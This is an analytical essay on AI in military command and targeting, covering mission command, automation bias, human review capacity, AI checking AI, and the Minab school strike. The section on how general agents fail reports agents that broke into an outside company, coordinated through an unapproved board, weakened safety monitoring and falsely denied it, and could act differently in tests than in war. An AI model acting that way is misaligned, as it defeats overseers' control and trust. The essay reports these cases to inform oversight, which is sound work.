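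The report predicts that cyber defenders will gain in the long run. A defender has to protect millions of lines of code, and an attacker needs to find only one flaw in them. AI can help remove flaws before anyone installs the software. The report's main findings, as reprinted by Homeland Security Newswire, include the qualification that attackers will always be able to get into some networks. For example, if AI removes 990 of a program's 1,000 flaws, attackers will have a much harder search but could still get in through any of the remaining ten.

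In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, also published by RAND, Sulmeyer (2026) is more worried about attackers. He argues that cyberattacks have rarely decided anything important because attackers could not predict the effects, had to work through complex classification rules and never had enough experts. AI agents mainly relieve the shortage of experts. Both views could be right at different times. Armed forces keep some software for decades, so attackers with AI may have years to exploit old code before the better code replaces it.

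### One AI commander or many

One might expect a brilliant AI to end delegation. If one system can out-think every brigade commander, it could give every order itself. Or each swarm could carry its own brilliant AI commander and need no headquarters.

RAND expects forces to keep mission command, in which senior leaders set the objectives and local units decide how to reach them. RAND's reasoning, as ScienceBlog explains it, is that one headquarters cannot run everything, more because it lacks information than because it lacks intelligence. For example, a company at a river can see that the bridge has collapsed, while the headquarters knows that the neighbouring brigade is six hours late. Making both more intelligent would not tell either what the other knows.

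They could of course send each other everything, if the links held. Some invented numbers show why that matters. Headquarters makes the right choice 90% of the time with fresh reports and 40% of the time with old ones, while a local unit on its own is right 75% of the time. If the enemy jams the link half the time, central control is right in

0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 65%

of cases, which is worse than leaving everything to the local unit. A mixed system, in which headquarters directs while the link works and the unit decides when it doesn't, is right about 83% of the time. With a perfect link there would be no reason to leave anything to the unit. RAND's conclusion thus depends on an enemy who can cut communications, which seems a safe assumption in a war between major powers.

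Spreading command out also helps it survive attack. In Breaking Defense (2024), Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, called Western command systems "inherently fragile" because they process information at central hubs. Another speaker said a typical command post would last minutes on the front in Ukraine. Kaushal expected better processing to move key decisions to the edge of the network, where there is no single hub to hit.

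Johnson uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on industrial accidents to raise a problem that mission command doesn't solve. In a complex system, people close to a problem need to make the decisions, because only they can see what is odd about it. But a tightly coupled system, in which one failure quickly sets off the next, needs central control because there is no time for local experiments. A force of AI-directed swarms would be both complex and tightly coupled. If a software fault makes drones treat a friendly radio signal as hostile, the unit under attack will notice first, but only a central order can stop every swarm in time.

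Better surveillance also creates what Johnson calls "tactical generals", senior officers who can watch a platoon on a screen and are tempted to command it. A general AI could watch and command every platoon at once. The technology itself would not prevent this, so a force that wanted local commanders to act on their own initiative would have to limit what the central system may order.

### Better odds in the same gambles

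In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that even a perfect intelligence would win a war easily. He starts from the fact that opponents learn to be unpredictable.

In a simple game, an attacker can go north or south and the defender can guard only one route. The attack succeeds 80% of the time if the defender is absent and 20% if the defender is waiting. If the defender chooses by tossing a coin, the attacker succeeds half the time whichever route it takes. Greater intelligence can't improve the attacker's odds, because the coin tosses have no pattern to find.

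Real defenders are not coins. They have habits, their trucks leave tracks, and their officers talk on the radio. If an AI used such traces to find the unguarded side 70% of the time, the attack would succeed in

0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 62%

of cases. That is a valuable advantage, and over many battles it could decide a war, but the attacker would still fail nearly four times in ten. It might also find a third route that the defender has never considered. Weisiger's argument says less about that possibility, which is the one people who expect AI to produce a military genius have in mind.

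Weisiger's historical example is Germany's defeat of France in 1940. The Germans fooled the Allies about where the main attack would come and sent their tanks through the Ardennes forest. If French and British generals had understood this sooner and moved troops there, they could have cut off and surrounded the German army. Weisiger argues that an AI might have identified the attack as the best available option, but that the attack would still have been a gamble.

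He makes a similar point about speed. In Ukraine, new jamming or nets soon counter every successful drone, so an army has to keep replacing its equipment, and resupply limits what a faster AI can do with it. Many of the benefits of speed also come well before human-level AI. The planning example supports him, since ordinary automation left only one minute of staff work for a human-level AI to save. The rest of the possible gain comes from removing human review, which a reckless force could already do with today's models.

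Weisiger thinks an AI is most likely to outperform people by a wide margin in cyber operations. Even there, it would have no reliable way into a computer with no connection to other networks, although such attacks can succeed. The Stuxnet program reached an isolated Iranian nuclear plant in the 2000s, probably on a USB stick.

*Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, Marine Corps University Press, 2026) takes almost the opposite view. Zweibelson expects an intelligence so far beyond ours that conventional strategy stops applying, and imagines a "phantasmal war" in which two AI systems destroy each other and most modern technology within hours, while people barely understand what is happening. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since Zweibelson defines AGI as something that greatly exceeds people in every relevant field, which is much more than matching a skilled officer.

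His main support is an invented scenario and comparisons with earlier upheavals such as the hydrogen bomb, while Weisiger's evidence comes from wars between humans. Neither can show how a vastly superior mind would fight. But some of Weisiger's limits, such as the need for supplies and the impossibility of predicting an opponent's coin toss, would apply to any mind. And if Zweibelson is right that engineers will no longer understand how these systems work, Lacey's plan fails too, because nobody could be sure that the AI would follow the last order.

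Karl Mueller, who co-wrote the RAND report, argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that leaders who expect a rival's AI to be decisive may attack first, even if that expectation is wrong.

### Combining people and machines at the top

William Barry, Chase Metcalf and Aaron Wilcox, who teach at the US Army War College, propose dividing the work between people and machines by level. Writing for the Modern War Institute, they use two monsters from Greek myth to describe the choices. A centaur, with a human head on a horse's body, stands for a person who directs machines. A minotaur, with a bull's head on a human body, stands for a machine that directs people, as software already does in Amazon's warehouses.

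They expect minotaurs to take over in fast fighting, and think this may be appropriate. Their evidence comes from chess, where a person and a program together once played better than either did alone. But when a player has only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, the human adds nothing. They want centaurs for decisions that take days or weeks, such as whether to start a war or on what terms to end one.

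Chess shows that people stop improving a program's play when time is short, but it doesn't show that they help whenever there is plenty of time. Programs are now so strong that a human partner has little to add even in a slow game. If an AI matched or exceeded the best strategists, a general who overruled it might make the decision worse on average.

Their article also discusses the 1940 campaign but draws a different lesson from it. They cite the historian Marc Bloch, who served on a French army staff that year and blamed the defeat on rigid, slow thinking. This fits Weisiger's account, since the German gamble succeeded partly because the French were slow to recognise it. But the French needed to react within days, which a human staff with good software could do, so the case supports making headquarters faster but not removing the people from them.

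Johnson would keep people for a different reason. He argues that machines can't handle the orientation step of Boyd's loop well enough when the enemy reacts and the situation is new. This argument is strong against the models of 2022 and many of today's, but it doesn't apply to an AI that equals skilled officers, because such an AI could orient itself as well as they can. Johnson also cites Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century theorist, on how an opponent who reacts makes war unpredictable, but this is as true for a human general as for a machine.

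The better reasons for keeping people in charge have little to do with ability. Somebody has to decide what a war is for and what it is worth. An AI can calculate the losses from taking an island, but it has no standing to say that a country should accept them. Somebody also has to answer for the use of force, even if the machine is always the better strategist. INSS's *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare Part 2* concedes that handing the decision to machines would synchronise operations better, but rejects doing so because nobody would be accountable.

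It is less certain that leaders could use their authority in practice. In *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026) had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini respond to one another's moves in strategy scenarios, and expects a future in which governments' AI agents exchange dozens of moves a day. At that pace, sixty moves could change a strategy within two days of a president approving it. Leaders might be afraid to interrupt and end up as onlookers. Mazarr calls the evidence anecdotal because it comes from a small number of trials.

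Combined command also needs people who can take over from the AI. The Republic of Agora (2025) reprints a study that compared ways of organising a staff around AI agents. An "adaptive" staff, built on constant feedback, scored highest in every scenario, including those in which China disrupted the network. According to the study, success depends on officers who can audit the machine's advice and take control when the links fail. It is hard to see how officers would learn to do this if the AI did all the planning for ten years. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) states that the US Army has tried generative AI in planning and command exercises for several years, but that its effect on human decision-making is unexplored.

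### How a general agent can fail

A narrow program's failures are limited to its one job. A ship detector may mistake a ferry for a destroyer, but it will not decide to attack the port. A general agent can choose its own methods, which makes it useful in command but also gives it more ways to fail. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) warns that general-purpose models fail in new ways, can be manipulated, and have lied to and schemed against their own users in demonstrations.

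A general AI could misread the purpose of an order. If a commander told it to keep losses among supply convoys as low as possible, it might stop sending convoys. Losses would fall to zero, but the troops on the far shore would run out of food. A human logistics officer would know, without being told, that the convoys exist to feed the troops. Lacey recognises this danger and wants the commander's intent to spell out moral limits that earlier plans could leave to officers' judgement. But an order of 30,000 pages will contain gaps and contradictions, and under Lacey's rules nobody could correct them after the first shot.

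A human-level AI should understand the purpose of a convoy as well as an officer does, but it might still not follow its orders. Developers train agents by rewarding success on tasks, and an agent may learn to pursue whatever earned the reward even when it could explain what the user wanted. Mitre calls a system "misaligned" when it acts against its designers' or operators' intentions.

A general AI could act outside its authority, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026. In July, agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. The independent evaluator METR reported in August that hundreds of agents had joined in, and that agents meant to be isolated had communicated through an unapproved message board. In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one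 of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

A headquarters might authorise an agent to "secure the data" needed to track a fleet, and the agent might then break into the port computers of an ally or a neutral country. It would have done its job, but only a government has the right to take that step.

**Behaving differently under test.** Armed forces would test an AI commander in exercises before trusting it. If it made no serious mistake in 1,000 exercises, they could be 95% confident that its failure rate was below about 0.3%, provided that war resembled the exercises. But a general agent may be able to tell an exercise from a war, because exercises have umpires, end on schedule and kill nobody. It could then behave well in every exercise and differently in a war, even if nobody had planned it. METR judged that the agents in the July break-in were mainly trying to find out how the test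 was scored. An AI commander that learned what the umpires reward would get excellent marks, but those marks would be weak evidence of how it would behave in war.

The OpenAI cases apply only partly to war. They show that capable agents can exceed their instructions, work together without permission and mislead the people in charge, which matters to armed forces because they buy models from the same few companies. But the published incidents can't be used to estimate how often agents would do this in a headquarters, because nobody outside the company knows how many tasks went well. The July agents were also working on a hacking test, where breaking into systems was close to the assignment. And armed forces can restrict what an agent may reach on their networks more tightly than a research company usually does.

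Other differences make AI agents harder to use in war than in civilian work. A civilian agent rarely faces a government trying to deceive it, but a military agent may. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026) treats attacks that disrupt or manipulate military AI as a danger that research on the subject has largely neglected. Secrecy would also keep outside evaluators from examining most failures. Some military actions can't be undone, whereas a company can usually restore a damaged database from a backup.

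Copies of one model also fail together. If 50 human commanders each have an independent 2% chance of badly misreading an order, on average one of them will misread it, and the other 49 can notice and help. If they are replaced by 50 copies of an AI that has the same 2% chance but always reads the order the same way, the average is still one mistake per order. But 98% of the time none of the copies misreads it, and 2% of the time all 50 do.

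## What happens when recommendations outpace the people checking them

If software mistakes a tractor for a missile launcher, or a language model misreads an order, no harm follows as long as somebody notices before an aircrew releases a weapon. Armed forces that keep a human in the loop count on that person to catch such errors. This works only within review capacity, the number of recommendations that the available people can properly check in a given time. Faster software produces more recommendations but doesn't by itself increase review capacity.

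### What a proper check requires

Suppose software identifies a long vehicle in an orchard as a launcher and recommends a strike. A reviewer who looks at the same video and agrees has only repeated the software's work. To test the recommendation, the reviewer needs evidence from a separate source, such as a radio intercept or a witness. The reviewer also needs a current look at the site, because the database may be years out of date, as it was for the school in Minab. A lawyer has to judge whether the strike would be lawful, and somebody has to estimate how many civilians it might kill. The reviewer must also be able to refuse a strike without facing a senior officer's anger every time.

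Parts of this are legal duties. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, explains in an evaluation of the department's civilian-protection plan that the law of war requires US personnel to distinguish armed forces from civilians and to take precautions to protect civilians. A 2016 Central Command policy called for "all feasible precautions". What is feasible depends on the time available, and a headquarters can run short of time by generating targets faster than its staff can check them.

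### A thousand decisions an hour

In May 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, described a new goal that Army leaders were trying to use Maven to meet. They wanted units to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in one hour, choosing and dismissing targets on the battlefield, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025). People sometimes cite this goal as a rate that Maven has reached.

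Take a unit that receives 1,000 recommendations an hour and has 20 reviewers, as many people as the 18th Airborne Corps had in its whole targeting cell. Together they have 20 × 60 = 1,200 minutes of attention to give in that hour, so each recommendation gets

1,200 ÷ 1,000 = 1.2 minutes, or 72 seconds.

That assumes they take no breaks and never consult each other. If a proper check takes ten minutes, each reviewer completes six an hour and the unit completes 120, leaving 880 unchecked. After an eight-hour shift, 7,040 recommendations are waiting, and a new one at the back of the queue would wait almost 59 hours. By then the launcher would have left the orchard, and the reviewer would be studying a picture more than two days old.

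The ten-minute review time is an assumption. A strike beside an apartment block may need days of work, while a reviewer can dismiss an obvious tractor in seconds. But whenever recommendations arrive faster than people can check them, the unit has to discard some recommendations, add reviewers, shorten the check or automate it.

Discarding recommendations protects civilians because nobody bombs a target that the unit has dropped. But it is hard to choose which 120 to keep without leaving most of the decision to ranking software. If the reviewers sort all 1,000 themselves, at ten seconds each, the first look takes 167 minutes of their combined time and leaves enough for 103 full checks. Twenty people could therefore meet the Army's goal if about 900 of the recommendations were easy to reject, but not if 500 looked plausible. Mistaken rejections can also be dangerous, because a launcher that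 the unit drops from the list may fire at an airbase that evening.

The unit would need 167 reviewers on duty to check every recommendation properly, or about 500 across three daily shifts. That is 25 times the 20-person cell but only a quarter of the 2,000 people who supported its predecessor in 2003. A large force could provide that many reviewers.

The United States has instead cut some of its specialists in preventing civilian harm. A Pentagon programme begun before Pete Hegseth became defense secretary was meant to place such specialists in targeting teams, ProPublica reports. Hegseth has said such guardrails hinder combat forces. During 2025 the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre shrank from 40 people to nine, and Central Command's team has gone from ten to one, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026).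 The Inspector General also found that military organisations had lost or reassigned many of these staff and had stopped funding a shared database on civilian harm. Because the centre trained and advised units, its cuts leave reviewers with fewer experts to consult about civilians, but they can't be used to work out how many reviewers a targeting cell has.

Shortening each check lets a unit review more recommendations, but it misses more errors. In a hypothetical case, 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a ten-minute check catches 90% of the errors, and a 72-second check catches 40%. If the unit gives all 1,000 the short check, it misses 60 errors, and about one approved target in 16 is wrong. If it spends the same 20 hours giving 120 the full check and discards the rest, it misses about one error, and roughly one approved target in 90 is wrong. With the short check, the unit approves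 about eight times as many real targets, so a commander under pressure might prefer it.

A force can also shorten the process by removing a level of approval. The Daily Herald reports that Hegseth has allowed commanders to approve strikes without authorisation from above, and that some military leaders had found the older approval layers slow and bureaucratic. Removing a layer loses little scrutiny if the senior office only reread the same file, but more if that office had a lawyer or a source that the local commander lacks.

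The remaining choice is to automate part of the check. The civilian-protection centre built a prototype AI assistant to help staff analyse data on civilians near an operation. In an Army exercise, it reportedly cut the time needed for a civilian assessment by 97%, so ten hours of work would take 18 minutes. This could protect people if commanders now get assessments they would once have skipped. The centre also worked on a Maven tool that maps the civilian environment, which a defence official told The Intercept gave civilians a better layer of protection. But the 97% figure doesn't measure whether the assessments were right, and each assessment is another document that somebody has to check.

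### How readily people follow wrong advice

The arithmetic so far is based on the assumption that reviewers do better with more time. They may not, because people tend to accept a machine's recommendations without enough independent checking, which is called automation bias. It leads to errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss something because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject advice they should have taken.

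*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested these tendencies with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, each person had to identify ten partly hidden aircraft as friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested.

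People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. When the adviser was an AI, those who knew least about AI switched about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a little more background and fell to 16% among those with the most. A little knowledge seems to make people too confident in AI, while more knowledge seems to make them careful. These rates don't measure how often people were wrong, because switching can also correct a mistake.

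In a second experiment, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the first survey. They examined the easier rounds in which an AI had contradicted the person's first answer. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public. Both groups rejected correct advice far more often, in about 45% of these rounds. An analysis of only the rounds with wrong advice, adjusted for differences between the groups, predicted that cadets would follow it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

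This is encouraging for armed forces and is some of the only direct evidence on people training to be officers. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' education may explain the difference, though they can't prove it. The public may have been a weak comparison group, because it got only 52% of the practice images right, barely better than guessing, while the cadets got 77%. But the cadets' advantage remained after adjusting for practice scores.

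A difference that probably matters more is that people working through a queue of recommendations in a targeting cell see the machine's answer first. Participants in the experiment committed to an answer before they saw any advice, which is known to reduce over-reliance. They also judged ten aircraft, not hundreds in a shift, and the experiment couldn't measure errors of omission. The cadets' 8.3% is therefore probably too low for a tired reviewer using Maven.

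The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers told them that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of rounds against 4.6%). Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-placed trust. But the researchers set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the label was no evidence of quality. An army will describe nearly every system it issues as tested, and cadets who respond sensibly to that description could still trust a tool that fails in snow.

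More accurate software can make people worse at catching its errors. A research review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Fewer errors may still get through overall. For example, if accuracy rises from 90% to 99% and reviewers relax so much that they catch 10% of errors instead of 80%, the number of uncaught errors per 1,000 recommendations falls from 20 to nine.

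Training people simply to distrust the machine would also be a mistake. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### Advice that comes with reasons

The advisers in these experiments gave a verdict, as a vehicle detector does. A language model also gives reasons. Fluent explanations make advice seem more credible, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a study of how these models handle claims about cause and effect. The reasons can help a reviewer find a mistake, but they can also convince the reviewer that flawed advice is correct.

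Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with high-school graduates who couldn't work out the answers themselves. Each participant judged a language model's answers to eight difficult science and mathematics problems. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned extra money for correct judgments. They were split into five groups of 25, which differed in what they saw besides the answer. The table shows four of the groups, and its last column is calculated from the study's accuracy scores.

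| What people saw | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Answer and the model's working | 76% | 55% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided reasons persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their evidence that one-sided reasons increase trust is stronger for right answers than for wrong ones. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the rise from 53% to 58% is about five judgements and could easily be chance. People in every group accepted about half of the wrong answers, even with money at stake, which is a more worrying result.

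An officer who reads that launchers in this orchard usually leave for the quarry is in a similar position to these participants, because the pattern takes so long to confirm. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research which found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A model that names the four nights and links to the four videos therefore helps the officer much more than one that writes a persuasive paragraph about enemy habits. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that earlier studies also found that stating the model's uncertainty can reduce over-reliance, though findings on explanations in general conflict. All of this takes time to read. At four words a second, a reviewer with 72 seconds could read about 290 words and would have no time left to look at a picture.

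AI-generated plans can persuade people in the same way as AI-generated targets. In July 2025, players in a wargame at the US Army War College asked a language model for help with an operation in the Pacific. Wilcox and Metcalf report that the plan looked sound but did not account for limited resources. The players discovered the problem after 30 minutes, yet one of them still deferred to the model, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team adjusted late and nearly lost. This was one team with a 2024 model, and a human planner's bad first draft might have held them back as well. But it does show that people may not drop a plan even after they notice an error in it.

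### "Accept, accept, accept"

Manson gives the best-known account of a reviewer at work, describing an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came round to it. According to GZERO Media, he found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared on his screen, with little idea why the machine had flagged them.

A reviewer who quickly accepts almost every recommended target may be showing automation bias, or the system may be right nearly every time. Even a careful reviewer will click "accept" almost without pause if 98 of every 100 targets he receives are good. His commanders could find out which it is by adding known mistakes to the queue, such as tractors marked as targets, and counting how many he rejects. If he accepted 19 of 20 planted mistakes, his approval of the system's real recommendations would be very weak evidence that they were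 correct.

CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality" because it puts the relevant data on one screen and makes the AI's labels easy for people to validate. CSIS offers no measurement of rigour, but Cukor's estimate that staff once spent 97% of their time collecting data lends the argument some support. If the other 3% went to analysis, a ten-minute check included 18 seconds of it. If Maven lets a reviewer open and read the evidence in 30 seconds, a 72-second check leaves 42 seconds for analysis, more than twice as much as before.

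That would be a real improvement, but collecting data is sometimes how people notice that something is wrong, such as when an analyst opens a recent image and sees a playground. Software also can't speed up every kind of collection. If the latest picture of the site is a year old, somebody has to send a drone, which may take an hour to arrive. Commanders also have to use the saved time for judgement, whereas the vision of 1,000 decisions an hour favours using it on more targets.

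### A second AI as the reviewer

If people can't keep up, another AI could do the checking. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that Chris Painter, the president of METR, told senators that AI agents act so fast and in such volume that detailed human supervision is often impossible. Painter also said that technology companies already rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Maven's newer tools for flagging inconsistent intelligence are a step in the same direction.

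A checker that relies on the same old record as the first system will repeat its mistake, so the benefit of adding one depends on how many errors the two share. In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations with 100 errors, a checker might miss every shared error and 10% of the rest.

| Share of errors common to both systems | Errors left after the AI check |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| One-fifth | 28 |
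| Half | 55 |
| All | 100 |

Adding more checkers of the same kind helps little. If every system shares half the errors, a third AI would reduce the 55 errors to about 51, and adding more models could never reduce them below 50. A new satellite image might help more than ten more models reading the old one.

An AI checker can at least help reviewers focus on likely errors. Suppose half the errors are common to both systems and the checker raises a false alarm on 5% of the 900 correct recommendations. It flags 45 real errors and 45 false ones. The 20 reviewers can give all 90 a ten-minute check and have time for 30 spot checks. But the checker misses the other 55 errors, and the reviewers miss four or five of the flagged ones, so about 60 survive, minus any that the spot checks catch. The same number survived when people spent 72 seconds on every recommendation. If only a fifth of the errors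 are common to both systems, about 35 survive, and the checker is clearly worth having.

Language models, like people, may defer to other software. *Trusting the Tool* examines models that look for security flaws in code with help from a narrow scanning program. It reports that the models defer to some of the scanner's evidence more than the rest. The study also tries remedies developed for people, such as making the model commit to an answer before it sees the scanner's result. Armed forces could do the same by giving the checking model the raw images and reports but holding back the first system's conclusion.

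They could also measure how independent two systems' errors are. If each system gets 10% of the same known cases wrong and their errors are independent, both should fail on about 1% of the cases. If both fail on 6%, most of their errors are shared. The test costs much less than a missile, but its result applies only to cases like those tested. An enemy who learns what fools one model will also try it on the other.

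### Does approval amount to control?

The US military answers most of these worries by saying that commanders always make the final call. But at a hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In the interview with Bateman, Manson asked whether people have enough time to decide, and whether they would doubt the machine or themselves first.

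One test of human control is whether the officer's approval changes what happens. Suppose two officers must each approve a strike before it happens. The first approves 98% of the correct recommendations and 97% of the wrong ones, while the second approves 95% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. The military could truthfully say that both officers are in the loop and make the decision, but only the second keeps many wrong targets from being hit.

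Defenders of the current practice can reply that, besides filtering out errors, a signature makes a named person answerable, so that person has a reason to be careful and a court has somebody to question. This is a good reason to keep the signature, but it is hard to hold an officer responsible for missing something nobody could have found in 72 seconds.

A commander can also exercise control without examining each target. A rule that every target needs two independent sources and a picture from the past week is a human decision that applies to all 1,000 recommendations. The commander could then inspect a random sample, as a factory does, and stop the process if it contains too many errors. If 10% of the recommendations are wrong, a sample of 120 will contain about 12 errors, enough to reveal a serious problem. If 1% are wrong, the sample will contain no errors about 28% of the time. Strikes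 can't be recalled like a bad batch from a factory, so someone has to study the sample before the force strikes the other 880 targets.

The filtering and the sampling both depend on someone finding out afterwards which approvals were wrong. According to The Intercept, Admiral Cooper said in May 2026 that he knew of one active civilian-casualty investigation from the 13,629 munitions used in the Iran campaign, and that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. With so little follow-up, Central Command cannot know how often its reviewers approve a wrong target.

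## Mistakes in fast AI-assisted campaigns

When an AI-assisted strike kills the wrong people, the cause may be the software, the data it received, haste, or a decision that someone would have made without the software. These causes often overlap, and armed forces rarely publish the records needed to tell them apart. Most public evidence therefore comes from anonymous officials, journalists and groups that count casualties.

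### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. No other American targeting error this century has killed as many children.

Other counts differ. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* says Iranian state media reported at least 168 dead children and 14 dead teachers, while Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children. OHCHR's *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk* (2026) gives 168 as the combined total for pupils, teachers and others. Many of the figures come from Iranian officials or state media, and the US government has confirmed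 none of them.

President Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame for the strike. But Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. Officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the missiles were American.

The school stands on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Satellite images show a single compound in 2013 and, by 2016, a fence and a separate entrance for the school. By 2018 the school had brightly painted walls and a football pitch. It also had a website and a label on Google Maps, according to *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo*, a Slovenian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. American targeting data still listed the building as a Guard facility,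 despite the analyst's 2019 note.

The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* repeats a New York Times finding that targeting officials relied on satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. But an image of that age would date from 2019, when the fence and football pitch were already there. Either the image was older than reported, or somebody looked at a picture of a school and didn't recognise it. A newer image would have helped in the first case but perhaps not in the second.

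Commanders may also have had a warning. According to Straight Arrow News, CNN reported in July that the Pentagon's targeting systems marked some records on Iran as outdated and in need of review, and that senior commanders approved some of the targets in those records anyway. Two of CNN's sources said commanders did this for "expediency" as they rushed to build the target lists, and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school. If so, commanders overrode warnings in the databases like those some Central Command staff expected from Maven.

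In September 2026 the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the United States had acted on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without adequately verifying it, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. This differs from the explanation that a building had an old label, and it could explain some of the hurry, since a commander might leave. The two explanations could both be true if the intelligence led planners to a record of the compound that still included the school, but nobody has published evidence for that.

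The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, because the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would require. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the findings and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

AI's part in the strike is less clear. Staff loaded the site into Maven with other possible targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day. Preparing such lists used to take hours, and Maven cut much of the work to minutes. The software may therefore have helped put the school on the first day's list, but it used a false record that people had supplied. No public evidence shows that a vision model mislabelled the building or that a language model invented anything about it.

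None of the Pentagon's specialists in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. Officials told Bloomberg that the reasons were staff cuts and a decision to keep the specialists out of planning. It is unclear whether the specialists would have raised questions about the school if they had reviewed the site.

The officials blame the pace. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to finalise more than 1,000 targets. But the label on the school had been wrong for about nine years, so the rush removed a chance to find the error rather than creating it. The check would have been fairly quick. If an analyst needs 30 minutes to compare a record with a recent image, 1,000 targets take 500 hours, or 25 hours for each of 20 analysts. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, which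 is a reason to hit many targets at once but not to include a building with an out-of-date file.

In March, Central Command appointed a general from outside the command to lead a formal investigation, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. By September, officials said the inquiry had been all but complete for months, but the Pentagon has not published it. A separate intelligence review seems to have stalled. *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), a summary of CNN's reporting by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, states that the review's first two phases confirmed American responsibility within a week, but that the Pentagon never authorised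 the third, which was meant to find out why the strike happened.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven's computer vision reached Somalia in December 2017, when American forces were fighting the Islamist group al-Shabaab. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for The Intercept and the casualty-monitoring group Airwars, compared the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. The first three rows of the table give the counts in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), and the last row is derived from them.

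| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths more than tripled, mainly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike for about 19. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be due to chance, because only about nine of the earlier 64 strikes (one in seven) did so. If the true share had stayed the same, a gap this wide would still appear roughly a quarter of the time.

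The rules for strikes changed in the same years. In 2016 the Obama administration allowed strikes to protect African troops fighting al-Shabaab, according to The War Horse. In March 2017 Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before that, forces needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would come to harm. His administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. The Intercept (2025) reported that attacks in Somalia tripled after Trump relaxed the rules. The looser rules could account for the whole increase without any AI.

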